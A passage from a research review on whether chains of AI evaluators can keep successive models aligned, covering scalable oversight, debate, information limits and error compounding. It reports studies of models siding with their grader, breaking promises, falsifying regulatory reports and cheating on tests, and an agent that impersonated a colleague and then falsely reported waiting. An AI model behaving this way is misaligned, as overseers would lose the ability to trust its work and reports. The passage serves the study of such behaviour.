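Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a schemer passes every test. After ten passes, the probability is

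P(scheming) = (0.9/1024 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.9/1024 + 0.1) ≈ 9%

That is about ninety times as high. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would still leave it at 9%, but one good test that didn't depend on the theory could lower it considerably. In a real assessment, nobody would know the 10% figure, and many of the links between papers would be harder to see than a shared theory.

### The remedies Bowkis and colleagues consider

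One remedy is to train agents on tasks that people can judge and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't. For example, an agent that learned to predict the results of existing honesty tests might then be good at designing new ones. Bowkis and colleagues see two difficulties. The agent learns only what the existing tests measure, so if those don't measure honesty well, its own tests won't either. And people can't confirm that the skill has carried over without judging the harder task, which they can't do. A good theory of how models generalise would help, but nobody has one yet.

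The other remedy is scalable oversight, including the recursive schemes themselves. Splitting a hard judgement into parts helps if the parts are easier to judge, but some of them may still be fuzzy. Experts could agree on every detail of an experiment on one specially trained model and still disagree about how much it reveals about Agent *N*+1. The answers to such questions are also probabilities that depend on one another, and existing schemes have no good way to combine them. Debate between two AI models, for instance, breaks a claim into a deductive argument, where the parts fit together by logic.

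People could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, which would make the evidence easier to combine but leave them relying on the agent's choice. Engineers who write safety cases sometimes draw explicit networks showing which pieces of evidence depend on which others, and Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers could borrow the method. They also suggest "compactification", in which an agent would periodically carry out a few new studies designed to capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the larger body's conclusions, and the accuracy of its predictions would be the score.

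This would give human reviewers much less to read. It wouldn't remove a mistaken assumption that ran through all the research, because the studies that best predicted the other conclusions would be ones that kept the assumption. But reviewers would be more likely to notice the assumption in five papers than in five thousand.

Bowkis and colleagues propose several experiments to find out how serious these problems are. In one, a red team would use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a blue team would use its own agents to look for them. In another, non-experts would use different kinds of AI help on questions that experts can already answer. The case so far is mainly an argument about what to expect, and they haven't yet measured how often a convincing assessment is wrong. The argument still raises a serious problem for the induction, which works only if each generation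 is aligned and people know that it is.

### Whether the first link is sound

Some researchers think today's models come close to what the base case requires. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considered most current language models "pretty well aligned", but he remained very worried about future ones.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a real example of the kind of assessment Bowkis and colleagues have in mind. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. It based its claim that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely partly on its experience with earlier Anthropic models, which is a small inductive step, and partly on examining how it had trained the new models and testing them directly. The report also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, so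 an Anthropic model is already commenting on the evidence about Anthropic's models.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this reasoning for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

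In a chain of model generations, why the models agreed matters more than that they agreed. A model can't pass its limited capability on to its successor, which is meant to be more capable. If limited capability keeps Agent *N* safe, people can learn little about Agent *N*+1 from Agent *N*'s good record.

That reassurance may already be weakening. In November, METR followed up with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more non-public data. METR again rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Showing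 that a model is too weak to be dangerous will therefore become harder, even when it is true.

None of this is evidence that Anthropic's models were misaligned, or that each generation was less aligned than the one before. Jurkovic and colleagues assessed one company's models at one point in time. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. The review does show that outside experts with access to a large company's internal report couldn't establish the base case by relying on alignment alone.

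Better scores on alignment tests wouldn't necessarily change that. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or has taught it to do well on the benchmarks.

### Siding with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for part of this problem. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's output. A model that aims to please the grader and a model that aims to do what its developers want will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. A test can tell them apart only by making what the grader rewards conflict with what the developers want.

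The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy of it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, from a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards one coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. A second copy learned the reverse. The styles were matters of taste, like single or double quotation marks. If *R* is how often a copy uses style *f*, the measure is

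gap = *R*(grader wants *f*, leadership doesn't) − *R*(leadership wants *f*, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For their main results, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds so they could compare very common styles with very rare ones.

The researchers had to give the two parties opposing tastes because, when earlier documents described only one party's taste, models tended to assume that the others shared it. If the researchers had stated the grader's taste in the prompt, a capable model might have recognised the test. They checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most cases, though the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

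They then applied it to four stages of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more at later stages. The balance between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to authority in general. The trend was clear on short programming problems but mixed on some other tasks.

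The most striking result concerned honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

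The late model had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. So believing that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior the most, making it more honest than the early model. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

Training that rewarded cheating strengthened the effect in other models. On one of the style choices, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests. The same gap rose from 2 to 15 points in the comparison for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

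These results support Christiano's claim that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, since the shift appeared during training that applied such pressures. They also make his plan to avoid those pressures look harder to carry out, because AI companies now rely heavily on this training. The results weaken the premise that training on good judgements produces a model that shares the aim behind them. A model whose aim is its grader's approval has no clear aim when there is no grader, which is the case whenever an assistant advises on something people can't check. Højmark and colleagues add that further alignment training may only teach such a model what graders want to see.

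A model needn't mention any of this in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, which acted as the automated researcher in Chen and colleagues' experiments. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was thinking about a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one.

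But the four stages came from one training run and can't stand in for four generations, because no stage helped to train or judge a later one. All of them lacked the safety training that a released model receives, and the tasks were mostly short pieces of programming. The method compares only the parties named in the documents, so something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might have influenced the model more than the grader did. Training on the documents could also have changed the model in ways the researchers didn't intend.

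The study gives evidence about ε, the new error that each generation adds in the inequality for Christiano's basin of attraction. It doesn't measure *c*, the share of old error that survives correction. If each new model picks up the habit from its own training and safety training removes most of it, the chain could still stay aligned. If a model that seeks approval also helps write its successor's tests, some of the habit may survive the correction, and the error could build up over generations.

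## The view that recursion cannot outrun its outside evidence

Even if every assistant in a chain is aligned and no judgement gets garbled along the way, the last evaluator can't know more about whether a piece of work is correct than can be learned from the evidence that went into the chain. This limits how much even a successful chain could achieve, but it doesn't predict whether recursive evaluation will succeed. People on both sides of the argument about alignment could accept this limit.

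### The data-processing inequality

The limit comes from a theorem in information theory. *Mutual information*, written I(A;B) and measured in bits, is the amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. Suppose a fact W leaves traces in some data X, and someone computes Y from X alone. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the theorem in this form:

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

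Processing data can't make it more informative about a fact than it already was. Software can sharpen a blurred photograph of a number plate, but if two different plates would have produced identical photographs, no software can recover from the photograph which one was on the car.

For recursive evaluation, let C be whether a piece of work is correct, let Z be everything the evaluators can draw on, and let V₁ to Vₙ be their verdicts. Then

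I(C; V₁, …, Vₙ) ≤ I(C; Z)

This holds for any number of evaluators, however capable and honest, because their verdicts can depend on the truth about the work only through Z. Verdicts here include critiques and critiques of critiques.

### An evaluator who is right 80% of the time

A yes-or-no question with even odds starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If the base evaluator is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, then after hearing the verdict the remaining uncertainty is

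−0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.72 bits

So the verdict supplied about 0.28 bits.

Suppose this evaluator is a building inspector who visits a house, and everyone else sees only the verdict, "safe" or "unsafe". Ten models could debate the verdict, criticise one another and train successors on the result, and their final answer would still be right at most 80% of the time. Fano's inequality, which converts missing information into a minimum error rate, gives a minimum of exactly 20% here.

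If nine inspectors visit the house and err independently, their verdicts together provide about 0.92 bits of information, whereas nine photocopies of one inspector's report provide 0.28 bits, the same as the original report alone.

In most recursive schemes, later evaluators see the work itself as well as earlier verdicts, and they draw on their training. All of that belongs to Z, so the real ceiling may be far above 0.28 bits. Nobody knows how far, which makes the theorem hard to use as a forecast.

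### How a student can beat its teacher

A model can become more accurate than whoever trained it without exceeding the ceiling. Suppose a teacher marks 1,000 programs that all contain the same kind of bug, and wrongly passes 200 of them at random. A student that prefers simple rules will learn that such programs are faulty and fail all 1,000, so it is right every time although its teacher was right only 80% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem because the student pooled 1,000 labels to answer what is in effect a single question.

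This stops working if the 200 programs have something in common. If the teacher passes buggy programs whenever they have tidy comments, the student learns to pass them too. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarises earlier theory in which students inherit a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data allows them to correct the labels.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved in simplified models that a student can beat its teacher in three ways. The student can smooth over noise that the teacher fitted too closely, its built-in bias toward certain solutions can suit the task better than the teacher's does, or it can learn the easy parts of a task from the teacher and supply the hard parts from its own broader pre-training. In the third case, the student creates no new evidence because it is using evidence from pre-training that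 the teacher lacks. This may explain much of what Burns and colleagues saw in their weak-to-strong experiments.

How long the student trains also matters. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed a simple network teaching a more flexible one. With plenty of data, the student corrected its teacher's labels early in training, but further training could make the student worse. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on the student's error that point to the same danger. The bounds also show that a teacher that generalises poorly or is badly calibrated limits even a strong student.

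This kind of gain probably runs out over successive generations. Once a student has averaged away its teacher's random errors, the labels it produces for its successor contain mostly systematic errors.

### Limits of computation

Many facts follow from evidence people already have, but are too laborious to work out. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned chess from the rules alone. The rules are short, yet the trained network holds megabytes of strategy. By the data-processing inequality, AlphaZero gained no information, because an observer with unlimited computing power would have known all of that strategy from the rules. Real opponents have limited computing power, so they can't work it out from the rules in the same way.

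Finzi and colleagues therefore propose a different measure, *epiplexity*, for the structure that an observer with limited computing time can learn from data. In one experiment, they trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after a fixed rule had updated it 48 times. One rule produced repeating patterns that the models learned almost at once. Another produced rows so disordered that the models learned nothing. With a third, the models kept learning throughout training. All three rules are about equally short, so extra computation can produce a lot of usable structure or none at all.

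For evaluation, the important distinction in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) is between more computation, which can improve access to information already in the inputs, and observation, intervention and independent verification, which can add new information.

### What debate can and can't settle

Debate shows how large the gains from computation could be. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two models argue for opposing answers, and a human judge picks a winner. The judge only needs to settle the last point on which the debaters disagree, rather than solve the problem.

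For their theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a *polynomial-time* judge, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If one model proposes solutions, the judge can also answer questions whose solutions are easy to check. With two models that debate perfectly, the judge can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponential time.

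One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob picks one that is. Alice then splits that half, and Bob picks again. After about 100 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Checking every number would take about 10³⁰ tests.

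Later theorems reduce the judge's work further. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step as wrong. If a circuit with *s* logic gates can compute the answer, the judge has to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters face *obfuscated arguments*, long arguments containing a flaw that neither side can find. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, avoid the problem by banning arguments that a few errors could overturn. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support her claim, and everyone agrees that the majority decides. If the claim is false, at least 17 of her 66 papers must fail to support it, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of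 finding one by picking at random. If she had said 50 of 99, a single bad paper could overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The paper's rules let him object instead that her claim is too sensitive to errors, and she loses.

Each level of splitting then multiplies Bob's guaranteed chance of catching a lie by 1/4. With three levels, his chance is at least 1/64 per debate, so about 300 debates would catch the lie 99% of the time. A full search would have to cover 99³, or nearly a million, small claims. An earlier protocol, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), handled the same kinds of problem but guaranteed honest answers only on average across many questions. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions.

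That black box is right by definition. Debate uses people's judgements of small claims to judge a large one, so if people are systematically wrong about the small claims, even perfect debate can repeat their mistake. In the prime-counting example, the answer also follows from the question alone. Irving and colleagues noted that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the debaters never reveal the coin.

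A model's parameters may in principle determine whether it is scheming, in which case the difficulty is computing what they imply. But an evaluator who sees only the model's test answers also lacks information, because a schemer and an honest model could give the same answers.

So far, experiments show less of the computational benefit than the theory predicts. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), debate did not significantly outperform asking a weaker language model to judge, unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

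### Checks that multiply the odds

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, applies the data-processing inequality to groups of unreliable evaluators. Suppose a check accepts correct answers with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*. Once it has accepted an answer,

odds of being correct after the check = odds before × *a*/*b*

The 80% evaluator accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 4. Aksu starts with an answer that has a 55% chance of being correct. One acceptance raises this to 83%, and five raise it to 99.9%.

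That calculation assumes that the checks' errors are independent. Aksu's information ceiling applies when all the checks depend on the same evidence Z. However many checks there are, they can't produce a more reliable decision than the best single decision based on Z. A check that reuses an earlier check's evidence multiplies the odds by a factor close to 1.

Aksu's result for recursive tasks is less encouraging than it first looks. Suppose a model splits a task into three parts, splits each of those into three, and continues to a depth of four, for a total of 121 steps. With seven good checks at every step, the whole task comes out right 99% of the time. But that requires 847 checks, and the seven at each step must err independently of one another. Measuring how good the checks are also requires examples with known answers.

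### Classifiers and proofs

The source of a check's evidence also explains a striking gap in Scrivens (2026), *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*. Scrivens considers a system that keeps proposing changes to its own parameters, and a gate that accepts or rejects each one. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step *n*, and *t*ₙ the probability that it accepts a safe one. The gate should keep total risk finite while letting the system improve forever:

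Σδₙ < ∞ and Σ*t*ₙ = ∞

One kind of gate is a statistical classifier, which estimates whether a change is safe from some of its features. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features, then *t*ₙ ≤ *K*·δₙ^γ, where *K* is a constant and γ is less than 1. To cut the risk, the classifier must also reject more safe changes. When the permitted risk δₙ shrinks like 1/*n*^*p* with *p* above 1, the total of *t*ₙ is finite and the system eventually stops improving.

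The other kind of gate is a *sound verifier*, which accepts a change only if it can prove the change is safe. Scrivens's example begins with a system already known to be safe by some margin *m*. If a change of a given size can shift the system's behaviour by at most *L* times that size, every change smaller than *m*/*L* is safe. The verifier accepts those changes, so it can keep accepting safe changes without ever accepting an unsafe one.

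Scrivens calculates that, over a million steps with a total risk budget of 1, the best possible classifier would accept about 87 safe changes and a verifier would accept about 500,000. The classifier's figure is based on two bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the verifier's is based on it being able to prove half of the safe changes safe.

The classifier and the verifier use different evidence. The classifier uses a handful of features, while the verifier uses every parameter as well as *m* and *L*. The verifier's advantage comes from those two numbers, which somebody had to establish. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, all 50 changes inside the approved range were safe, meaning only that the model didn't become more than twice as bad at predicting text. Scrivens estimated *L* from samples, so the guarantee depends on that estimate.

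The impossibility result doesn't apply where the features separate safe changes from unsafe ones perfectly, or under some unusually slow schedules for reducing risk. Scrivens also grants that a classifier may be good enough for a deployment of around 100 steps. The theorems cover gates on parameter changes, so they apply to AI graders of written work only by analogy, though a grader that judges a model by samples of its behaviour is much closer to the classifier.

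### Noise in self-play

Other theories describe what happens when a model learns from its own evaluations. Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, gives a condition under which one training step can be expected to improve a model:

ρ > (η*H*/2) · (ρ² + 1/*S*_G + 1/*S*_V)

Here ρ measures how well the model's scoring agrees with the true goal, η is the size of the step, and *H* is how sharply performance can curve over that step. *S*_G and *S*_V are the signal-to-noise ratios of generating and checking answers. More noise in either process makes the right-hand side larger and the condition harder to meet.

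The rules of Go determine the winner without noise. A language model checking its own answer has no such rules to rely on, and its checks are about as noisy as its answers. Chojecki calls this the "Hallucination Barrier" and recommends improving the verifier, for example by running code, using a proof checker or combining several judges.

It is less of a barrier than the name suggests. With small enough steps, the condition holds whenever ρ is above zero, so noise alone mainly slows learning. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it might still improve. Chojecki's assumption that systematic error is negligible is a larger problem. A1's blind spot for subplots is a systematic error, and smaller steps don't remove it.

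### The gap between solving and checking

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, treat a model's skill at checking as a kind of fuel. A model writes several answers, selects one with the help of its own scores, and trains on the selection. Let *U*ₛ be its uncertainty about its ordinary answers and *U*ᵥ its uncertainty about the selected ones. Both fall during training:

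d*U*ₛ/d*t* = −α*E* and d*U*ᵥ/d*t* = −β*E*, with α > β

The driving force *E* grows with the gap *U*ₛ − *U*ᵥ. Because solving improves faster than checking, the gap narrows, *E* shrinks, and progress slows exponentially towards a limit. A larger initial gap leads to a better final result.

These equations fitted ten rounds of training well for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. But Sun and colleagues chose them to match the observed pattern and didn't derive them from how networks learn. The equations also measure confidence, and a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

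To see whether outside help raised the limit, Sun and colleagues replaced some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. Accuracy on the training problems came out as follows:

| Model and problem set | Before training | Own answers only | With some DeepSeek-V3 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, MATH | 30.3% | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 73.4% | 88.5% | 88.6% |
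| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 36.0% | 49.2% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 63.1% | 88.7% | 87.9% |

The outside answers had about the same effect whether they arrived early, late or evenly spread. They helped on MATH, a set of competition problems, but on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, they did almost nothing or slightly lowered accuracy. In the one case where accuracy fell, the outside answers were less accurate than the ones the model was already selecting for itself. Outside evidence raises the limit only if it is better than what the model already has.

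Self-training can also make a model worse if it continues too long. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a method called R-Zero for 15 rounds. One part of the system invents problems, the other solves them, and the solver's most common answer counts as correct. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked in round 4 and later declined. They measured how much was new in each round by training a small model on the previous round's text and testing how badly it predicted the new round's text. By round 3, one round before accuracy peaked, there was almost nothing new. After that, the solver was mostly training on answers it could already give.

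*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback and sometimes do worse after trying, although training can make them better at it.

### What raises the ceiling

An experiment raises the ceiling because its result depends on facts not already in Z. Running a program on test cases also does this when real users or machines are involved. Otherwise, it mostly saves the evaluator from predicting what the code will do. A proof adds no information in this sense, since a theorem already follows from its axioms, but it lets a simple program check a conclusion that nobody could reach before. Experts add information when they know something the models don't and make different mistakes, whether they judge a sample of the work or write reference answers. Another copy of the same assistant, given the same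 documents, adds computing time but no information.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, show how evidence and computation can work together. They noticed that a model often can't find the mistake in its own solution but can when shown a correct one. So they showed one copy of a model the reference solutions and trained another copy, the verifier, to give the same feedback without them. In use, the verifier criticises an attempt, the problem-solving model revises it, and the two repeat this for up to 20 rounds.

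Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was tested on science questions that it had failed in every preliminary attempt. It got 1.5% right alone, 2.1% with an untrained copy of itself as verifier, and 21.0% with a trained copy. Qwen3-235B, a related model about thirty times its size, got 8.0% right without a verifier. The untrained verifier's scores rose from round to round, but accuracy did not change.

The verifier needed no reference solutions for the new questions, so what it had learned from the old ones carried over. To find out how much those solutions mattered, Wu and Raghunathan also trained the problem-solving model inside the loop, with and without them. These are the results on hard mathematics problems:

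| Training of the problem-solving model | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning until it stopped improving | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Further training with its own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Further training with feedback from the trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

All three versions were rewarded for matching known final answers, so they had outside evidence throughout. The ceiling is therefore consistent with most of the gain coming without reference solutions. Ordinary training had stopped producing gains from the known answers, and the feedback loop made better use of them. Reference solutions added about four more points by the last round.

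The method requires training problems that someone has already solved. For the fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, people would have to write the reference solutions, and the verifier would learn any systematic mistakes in them. Researchers can create some cases with known answers, for instance by deliberately training a model to deceive, but they would still need evidence that a verifier trained on those cases can recognise deception that arose by accident.

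## How fast errors compound across levels

Suppose a verdict passes through ten levels of evaluation. Each level is right 95% of the time, and a mistake at any level spoils the result. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten levels are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

For the whole evaluation to be right 99% of the time, each level would have to be right about 99.9% of the time. The economist Oliver Williamson used the same kind of multiplication to calculate how much is lost as instructions pass down the ranks of a firm.

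Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this calculation round to find how long a task a model can finish. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the number of steps a model can complete with probability *s* is about

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model that is right 99% of the time at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. An improvement that looks tiny on a short test can therefore let the model complete a chain ten times as long with the same chance of success.

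Evaluations that branch need much higher accuracy. If an evaluator splits every question in two, ten levels contain 1,023 judgements. At 99.9% accuracy per judgement, the chance that all are right is only 36%. Raising that chance to 99% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000. Debate avoids much of this problem because the judge follows a single branch down to one disputed point.

Sinha and colleagues offered their formula only as an illustration, because it assumes that errors are independent, that accuracy stays constant and that nobody corrects a mistake. The independence assumption alone makes a large difference. Ten levels that are each right 95% of the time could have an overall accuracy anywhere from 50%, if no two levels ever err on the same item, to 95%, if they all err on the same items. Shared errors therefore make a chain more reliable than the formula predicts, although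 they make voting much less useful.

Correction matters just as much. Let *e* be the chance that a level spoils a correct verdict, and *r* the chance that it repairs a wrong one. If a share *a* of verdicts is correct at one level, the share at the next is

*a*′ = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

When *r* is zero, this reduces to the simple formula, and accuracy keeps falling as levels are added. If *e* is 5% and *r* is 20%, accuracy never drops below 80%.

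### What long tasks show

Nobody seems to have measured errors through ten levels of critique. Most of the evidence comes from AI agents working on long tasks, where each step builds on earlier ones.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Its accuracy on individual turns was also falling.

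To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Larger models did better with long histories, but they were still vulnerable to histories full of errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer didn't have this problem, even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Deleting the history also helped models that didn't reason first. An assistant that sees a long list of faulty verdicts might similarly start to imitate them, so it may be safer to show it only the work it has to judge.

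Whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task is harder to establish. METR measures how long tasks take people and how often AI agents complete them. The philosopher Toby Ord initially suggested that an agent's risk of failure is constant over time, like a radioactive atom's risk of decaying. He abandoned this idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted curves with a parameter *k*, which is 1 if the risk is constant and below 1 if it falls. The values for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the value for people was about 0.37. If the risk for evaluators also fell over time, long chains would be safer than the simple formula suggests.

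But Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this kind of curve can't show that the risk falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% risk of failure in every hour, and half are hard, with a 50% risk in every hour. The risk never changes during any task, but the longer the tasks are, the larger the share of successes that come from easy ones. In the pooled results, the risk would therefore appear to fall from about 26% in the first hour to 17% in the second and 4% in the fifth.

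Zhao used repeated runs of the same task to avoid this problem. If the risk of failure is constant, the chance that two one-hour runs both succeed should match the success rate on two-hour tasks, because the total risk is the same. If the risk rises as an agent works, the two short runs should do better, because neither reaches the riskier second hour.

The short runs did better for all five frontier models in METR's older data, which is evidence against a constant or falling risk. In the newer data, the result held for three of the five frontier models that had runs from separate batches. In another check on the newer data, limited to tasks that people had been timed on, it held for none of ten models. Zhao also points out that long tasks may be harder for an AI than expected from their length. Researchers would need to observe the same task at several lengths to distinguish this from a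 risk that rises during a task.

Other results show success falling both faster and more slowly than steady compounding predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so steady compounding predicts 33% on tasks about four times as long, but the model managed only 22%. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) likewise reports that the risk of failure accelerates, and that performance can collapse within as few as sixteen steps that an agent chooses for itself. Across all ten models in *Beyond pass@1*, however, average success fell only from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, well above the 34% predicted by raising the short-task average to the fourth power. Averaging strong and weak models together explains some of this difference, but success was also slightly higher on the longest tasks, at 52.1%, which steady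 compounding can't explain.

Agents often miss chances to recover from mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original mistake typically came about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something the agents had seen or written contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

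Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

All of these runs failed, so they can't show how often agents recover in general. Restoring an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because many agents would have followed the same faulty plan again. The runs suggest that a separate judge reading the evidence the agents ignored could have caught many more of the mistakes.

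*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on long tasks and concludes that independent compounding is useful as a null model to compare results against, but is not a confirmed law. The survey describes a simulated vending business in which capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went wrong and rarely recovered. It also cites a medical oversight system, organised like a hierarchy of nurses, doctors and specialists, whose lower tiers caught up to 24% of individual agents' errors. That repair rate would be useful if it held in other settings, but it is the highest figure reported for one system.

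### Losses in an evaluation pipeline

The same multiplication appears in work on how researchers evaluate agents. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, divides a typical benchmark into three layers: creating the tasks, simulating the people an agent deals with, and grading the results. If *V*₁, *V*₂ and *V*₃ are the shares of valid information that survive at each layer, Caban's model is

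*V* ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃

Losses of 30%, 20% and 25% then leave at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42%.

Caban has evidence that the first two layers lose information. On one set of airline booking tasks, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the time. On a set of retail tasks, replacing one simulated customer with another changed agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points. The loss from grading could not be quantified for any of the five benchmark set-ups Caban examined. Some used a single fixed rule, so there was no second grader for comparison, and the one benchmark that partly relied on an AI grader had no published comparison with human grades.

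Caban calls the model a heuristic. The 42% depends on the layers losing information independently. If the three losses overlapped completely, 70% of the information would survive, compared with 25% if they never overlapped. Caban is more worried that the estimate for each layer is too favourable. When models from one company write the tasks, play the customers and grade the answers, they may share a bias that none of the separate checks reveals.

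The formula is still a useful warning against quoting the grader's accuracy as the accuracy of the whole evaluation, because even a perfect grader can't make up for a badly chosen task. But the 42% isn't the probability that a particular verdict is correct.

### Reliability amplification

Iterated amplification combines many calls to a model, and each call is another chance for failure. In 2016, Christiano proposed *reliability amplification* as a remedy. It uses several copies of an agent to produce one that fails less often, and it alternates with the steps that make the agent more capable.

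Suppose each call fails with probability ε, and one failure among ten calls ruins the combined answer. The combined answer then fails with probability

*q* = 1 − (1 − ε)¹⁰

If ε is 1%, *q* is 9.6%. Now let three such teams answer the question and take a majority vote. The vote fails if at least two teams fail, which has probability

3*q*² − 2*q*³

This is about 2.6%. Voting has removed most of the damage from combining ten calls, but the result is still worse than the original 1%. If the next model copies this result exactly and the cycle repeats, the failure rate grows quickly. Starting from 0.1%, it shrinks instead:

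| Starting failure rate | After one cycle | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6% | 13% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.003% | 0.00002% |

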